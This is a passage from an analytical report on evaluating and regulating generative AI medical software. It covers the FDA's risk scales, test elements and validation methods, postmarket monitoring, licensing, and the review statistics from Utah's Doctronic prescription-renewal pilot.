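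The FDA suggests judging risk on two scales. One is how much the system does by itself, which ranges from giving general information, to directing someone towards an action, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The other is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of the FDA's examples. Recommending a cream for poison ivy is low risk, while advising a patient on changing an insulin dose is high risk, even though it is only advice. Prescribing antibiotics without supervision for a confirmed throat infection is less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

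On these scales, Doctronic's system moves from supervised to autonomous action between phase one and phase two. Its drugs would fall at different points on the consequences scale, with an allergy tablet near the bottom and apixaban much higher. A single rule for the whole list would therefore be too strict for some drugs or too lax for others, which supports Utah's decision to move each group of drugs between phases separately.

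Covington, a law firm that advises device makers, notes in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that the FDA's two scales do not determine how much evidence a system at a given level of risk would need, or whether software counts as a medical device. The second question decides whether the FDA has any role in overseeing a system like Doctronic's.

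### Ten elements of testing

The FDA proposes to test a range of abilities, because no one could test a language model on every possible conversation. It compares this with the way clinicians qualify without being tested on every possible patient. The tests would cover the complete product, not just the language model inside it, and developers would choose from ten elements according to the product's use and risk.

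| Group | Elements |
|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising danger and escalating; staying within its permitted role; calibration, uncertainty and clinical deferral |
| Clinical skill | Medical knowledge; gathering and analysing information; calculations such as doses; communication |
| Generalisability | Consistency across repeated runs and rewordings; performance in different groups of patients |
| Independent action | Planning and using other software safely, with human checkpoints before irreversible steps |

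The calibration element comes closer than anything else in these schemes to requiring evidence about stated confidence. According to Innolitics, a system would fail on safety if it expressed false confidence about contested or outdated information. This requirement is sensible because a model that confidently recommends a withdrawn drug is dangerous.

But it is narrower than what a hospital needs before it lets a system act alone. A model could flag that experts disagree about a treatment and still be right on only 70% of the ordinary diagnoses it gives at 90% confidence. To detect this overconfidence, the developer would have to count errors above the confidence threshold, as in the previous section. The FDA could ask for this count under the same heading. It has not yet set a pass mark, and it is asking the public how large the studies confirming performance should be.

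Some of the other elements overlap with calibration. The FDA would count both failing to escalate and escalating too often as faults, so a system couldn't pass by sending everyone to an emergency department. Repeated runs would expose a system that gives different answers about the same patient, though consistent answers can still be wrong.

### Five ways to confirm the results

Good results on standard tests may not carry over to real patients. The FDA describes five ways to check, in increasing order of rigour and of risk to patients:

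- In a *retrospective evaluation*, the developer runs the system on information from past patients.
- In a *shadow deployment*, the system runs on current patients, but nobody caring for them sees its output.
- *Standardised patients* are actors who play a case, as in the AMIE study.
- In *clinician adjudication*, clinicians judge the system's work on real cases.
- A *prospective study* tests the system in care and follows what happens to patients, sometimes with random assignment.

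Shadow deployment is particularly good for measuring calibration because the system has to state its confidence before anyone knows the outcome. Its answer also can't change the treatment, whereas in the earlier sepsis example it did. It can still take months to find out which answers were right.

Phase one in Utah is closest to clinician adjudication, but it would fall short of one of the FDA's principles. The FDA wants whoever grades a system's answers, whether a person or a language model, to be independent of the company that sells the system and the company that built the underlying model. In Utah, Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the answers, and the agreement also provides for a language model to check all conversations as part of Doctronic's monitoring system.

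When a question has no single right answer, the FDA suggests comparing the system with a panel of qualified clinicians or with the median clinician in practice. The choice may decide whether a system passes. Most practitioners were badly wrong on the probability questions in the survey by Morgan and colleagues, so the median clinician would be easier to match on those questions than a panel.

### Less testing before sale, more monitoring afterwards

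The FDA is considering whether to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a product's benefits and risks if the company monitors it more closely after it goes on sale. This question could matter more than the list of tests. The monitoring might include repeating the original tests, having independent clinicians review a sample of real cases, and watching for distribution shift.

Innolitics strongly supports the trade. It argues that a study before sale tests one version of the software on one group of patients, while monitoring can reveal failures that nobody predicted. It adds that the cost of early studies can bankrupt a company before it earns anything. Innolitics has an interest in the outcome, because it helps companies build such products and get them through FDA review. Its point about unpredictable failures is still good, because no study of a few thousand patients can find every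 rare error.

The disadvantage is that patients bear the risk while the evidence accumulates. In phase three, Utah's agreement allows reviewers to examine between 5% and 10% of cases. If the cases are chosen at random and reviewers recognise every error in them, about 19 errors will go unseen for each one found with a 5% sample, and about nine with a 10% sample.

Monitoring methods also find different problems. Repeating the original tests can show that an update has made the software worse, but not that the patients have changed, because the test cases stay the same. Watching for distribution shift can reveal a change in the patients, but, as in the example of the imaginary screening centre, only a review that establishes the right answers can measure the software's errors.

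Whether it is acceptable to sell a system with modest evidence and good monitoring depends on how quickly an error does harm and how easily someone can reverse it. A company could reasonably start selling a system that recommends allergy tablets on this basis. Doing the same for insulin doses would be hard to defend, because monitoring might confirm a problem only after several patients had been injured.

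The FDA is already trying a version of this in a pilot called TEMPO. MedTech Dive reports that participating companies can collect data from real use without first getting the authorisation otherwise required before sale. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone with an AI voice agent.

Formal rules for generative AI may be a long way off. Covington notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that important guidance followed years later. In the meantime, the agency made policy partly through its decisions on individual products. If the same happens with generative AI, the first few products the FDA authorises may shape the standard of evidence more than the paper does.

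### A licence for software

Some researchers think that systems doing a clinician's work should be licensed, as clinicians are. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, called for common standards that define when an AI tool is ready to practise, in a *Health Affairs* article described by TechTarget. Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel published a licensing framework in *JAMA* in 2026, and Innolitics reports that the FDA cites it. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, quotes the FDA as saying that its approach draws on how clinicians are evaluated and credentialed but adapts this to the rules for devices.

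To practise, clinicians pass an examination, work under supervision, obtain a licence for a defined kind of practice and renew it regularly. For software, the examination would resemble the FDA's ten elements, and Utah's phase one is a form of supervised practice. Utah's list of drugs defines the scope of practice, and the state can refuse renewal at the end of each 12-month term.

A licence would have some advantages over separate agreements with each company. Every system would face the same examination, so a hospital could compare scores. A licence would also make it harder for a company to extend a system's role gradually after approval, a danger Mello raised about the Utah pilot. If the licence covered only renewals, the company would have to apply again before its system could change a dose.

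Software differs from clinicians in several ways that matter for licensing. A flaw in licensed software affects every copy. A company can also replace the language model inside its product overnight, sometimes because a supplier has changed it, whereas a doctor changes slowly. The FDA suggests repeating the original tests on a modified device. A software licence would need to apply to a particular version and lapse if someone changed that version without testing the result.

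The examination is also a weak point if it copies the one that doctors take. Medical licensing exams reward right answers and don't record how sure candidates are. A model that was right more often than GPT-3.5 in the study by Bentegeac and colleagues, but whose confidence was just as unreliable, could pass. An examination for software would need to record the stated confidence with each answer and score it with a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score. It should also include cases where the right response is to refer the patient.

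Doctors don't have to meet this requirement, but a supervisor can watch how a trainee doctor behaves when unsure, over several years and with many patients. A system that acts alone may have only a number or a fixed rule to determine when it stops, so its licence should depend on how well that number or rule works.

### Whether a physician should have to approve every decision

The dispute in Utah is about whether the law should require a human to review every decision. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, warned in January that using AI without physicians' input posed serious risks to patients and clinicians. Becker's Hospital Review lists concerns that people with substance use disorders might manipulate the pilot's system and that the system might miss subtle signs or drug interactions a physician would notice.

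Excluding controlled substances removes much of the first danger, but perhaps not all of it, because Doctronic's original list included butalbital, which can be habit-forming. The second concern is harder to dismiss, because a questionnaire can't show that a patient looks unwell. Requiring a physician to review the completed questionnaire would not solve this problem, because the physician wouldn't see the patient either.

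Oskowitz takes the opposite view. He told Politico that the system makes more checks than a typical physician visit and is "infinitely safer than a human doctor". He and his co-founder, Matt Pavelle, have a commercial interest, since Doctronic charges $4 for each renewal. More checks do not necessarily mean fewer mistakes. To support the claim, the company would need to compare harm among patients whose prescriptions its system renewed with harm among similar patients whose doctors renewed theirs.

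Physicians' organisations have interests too, because the system would replace work that their members do. Neither those interests nor the fee Doctronic's founders stand to gain from means that either side is wrong, but both are reasons to ask each side for data.

The better argument against compulsory review is that the review may be superficial and the delay harms patients. Utah's officials say that in ordinary practice a covering clinician works through a queue of renewals, often with little attention to recent tests. They also cite an estimate that links 125,000 American deaths a year to people not taking their medication as prescribed. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that difficulty getting prescriptions accounts for about 30% of the problem, but he included people who can't afford the drug. Faster renewals would help only some of these patients, and the pilot hasn't yet shown how many.

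The pilot's figures give a rough idea of what review contributes. Neither physician approved 22 of every 720 renewals that the system recommended, or about 3%. If all 22 were mistakes and a reviewer would have caught every one, then by the referral rule from the section on thresholds, reviewing all 720 is worthwhile when the harm from one mistaken renewal exceeds the cost of about 33 reviews. It probably does for apixaban and probably doesn't for an allergy tablet, so neither compulsory review for every drug nor autonomy for every drug looks right.

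The calculation uses an average, but some renewals of the same drug are much riskier than others. If the system's stated confidence were reliable, physicians could concentrate on the riskier ones. A request from a patient with steady doses and no new illnesses might need no review, while one with slightly inconsistent answers might deserve a careful look even if it triggered none of the fixed rules. Neither Whyte's warning nor Oskowitz's claim addresses whether the system can tell these requests apart.

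Utah could check whether the system's stated confidence is calibrated with little extra work, because physicians already read every request in phase one. The system would only have to record, before each review, its estimated probability that the renewal was appropriate. The main obstacle is the number of cases. Van Calster and colleagues suggest a minimum of 200 cases with each outcome for a calibration curve. If physicians question 9% of recommended renewals, reaching that minimum would take about 2,200 of them, and a group of 250 prescriptions would supply only about 23 questioned renewals. Physicians' approval would also be a poor reference standard until someone had checked it against what happened to the patients.
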